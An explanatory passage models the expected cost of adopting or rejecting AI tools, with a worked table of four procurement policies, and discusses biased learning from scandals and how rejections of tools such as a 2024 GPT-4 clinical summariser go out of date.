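An organisation can adopt a tool that fails or reject one that works. Let g be the share of tools on offer that would do more good than harm, α the share of those that the organisation rejects, and β the share of bad tools that it accepts. If rejecting a good tool forgoes a benefit B and accepting a bad one causes harm H, the average loss per tool is

g × α × B + (1 − g) × β × H

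The table assumes that 60% of tools are good and sets B at 100. The error rates for each policy are invented, and the figures leave out the cost of testing.

| Policy | α | β | Loss if H = 10 | Loss if H = 100 | Loss if H = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy everything | 0% | 100% | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Buy what colleagues recommend | 30% | 60% | 20 | 42 | 258 |
| Run a local test | 10% | 20% | 7 | 14 | 86 |
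| Ban everything | 100% | 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

On these assumptions, the local test does better than either buying every tool or banning them all when a bad tool's harm is between about a fifth of a good tool's benefit and seven times that benefit. Below that range, the organisation may as well buy without testing first, for example when a tool suggests clearer wording for internal emails. Above it, a ban is better than a test that lets through one bad tool in five, although a stricter test could be better still. A tool for an eating disorder helpline is probably above the range. Following colleagues' recommendations does slightly worse than buying everything when harm and benefit are equal, because it rejects too many good tools for the number of bad ones it stops.

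Organisations probably learn more from adopting a bad tool than from rejecting a good one. A bad tool can leave evidence such as wrong notes, court rulings or refunds, but a wrongly rejected one leaves none, as when Penda's software flagged a patient's heart and lungs and nobody could see the warning. Buyers will therefore hear much more about the bad tools they adopted, and may become too cautious after a scandal. Before the scandal they may be too trusting, because many errors go unnoticed.

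Rejections also go out of date. The tool that San Diego tested in 2024 used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, including its own output. Twenty-seven of the doctors' comments were about technical limits like this, such as a summary that covered only two notes. Kahl and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.1 can take in 400,000 tokens. A hospital that rejected the tool in 2024 for leaving out too many notes would have been right, but it would need to test the tool again before relying on that decision now.
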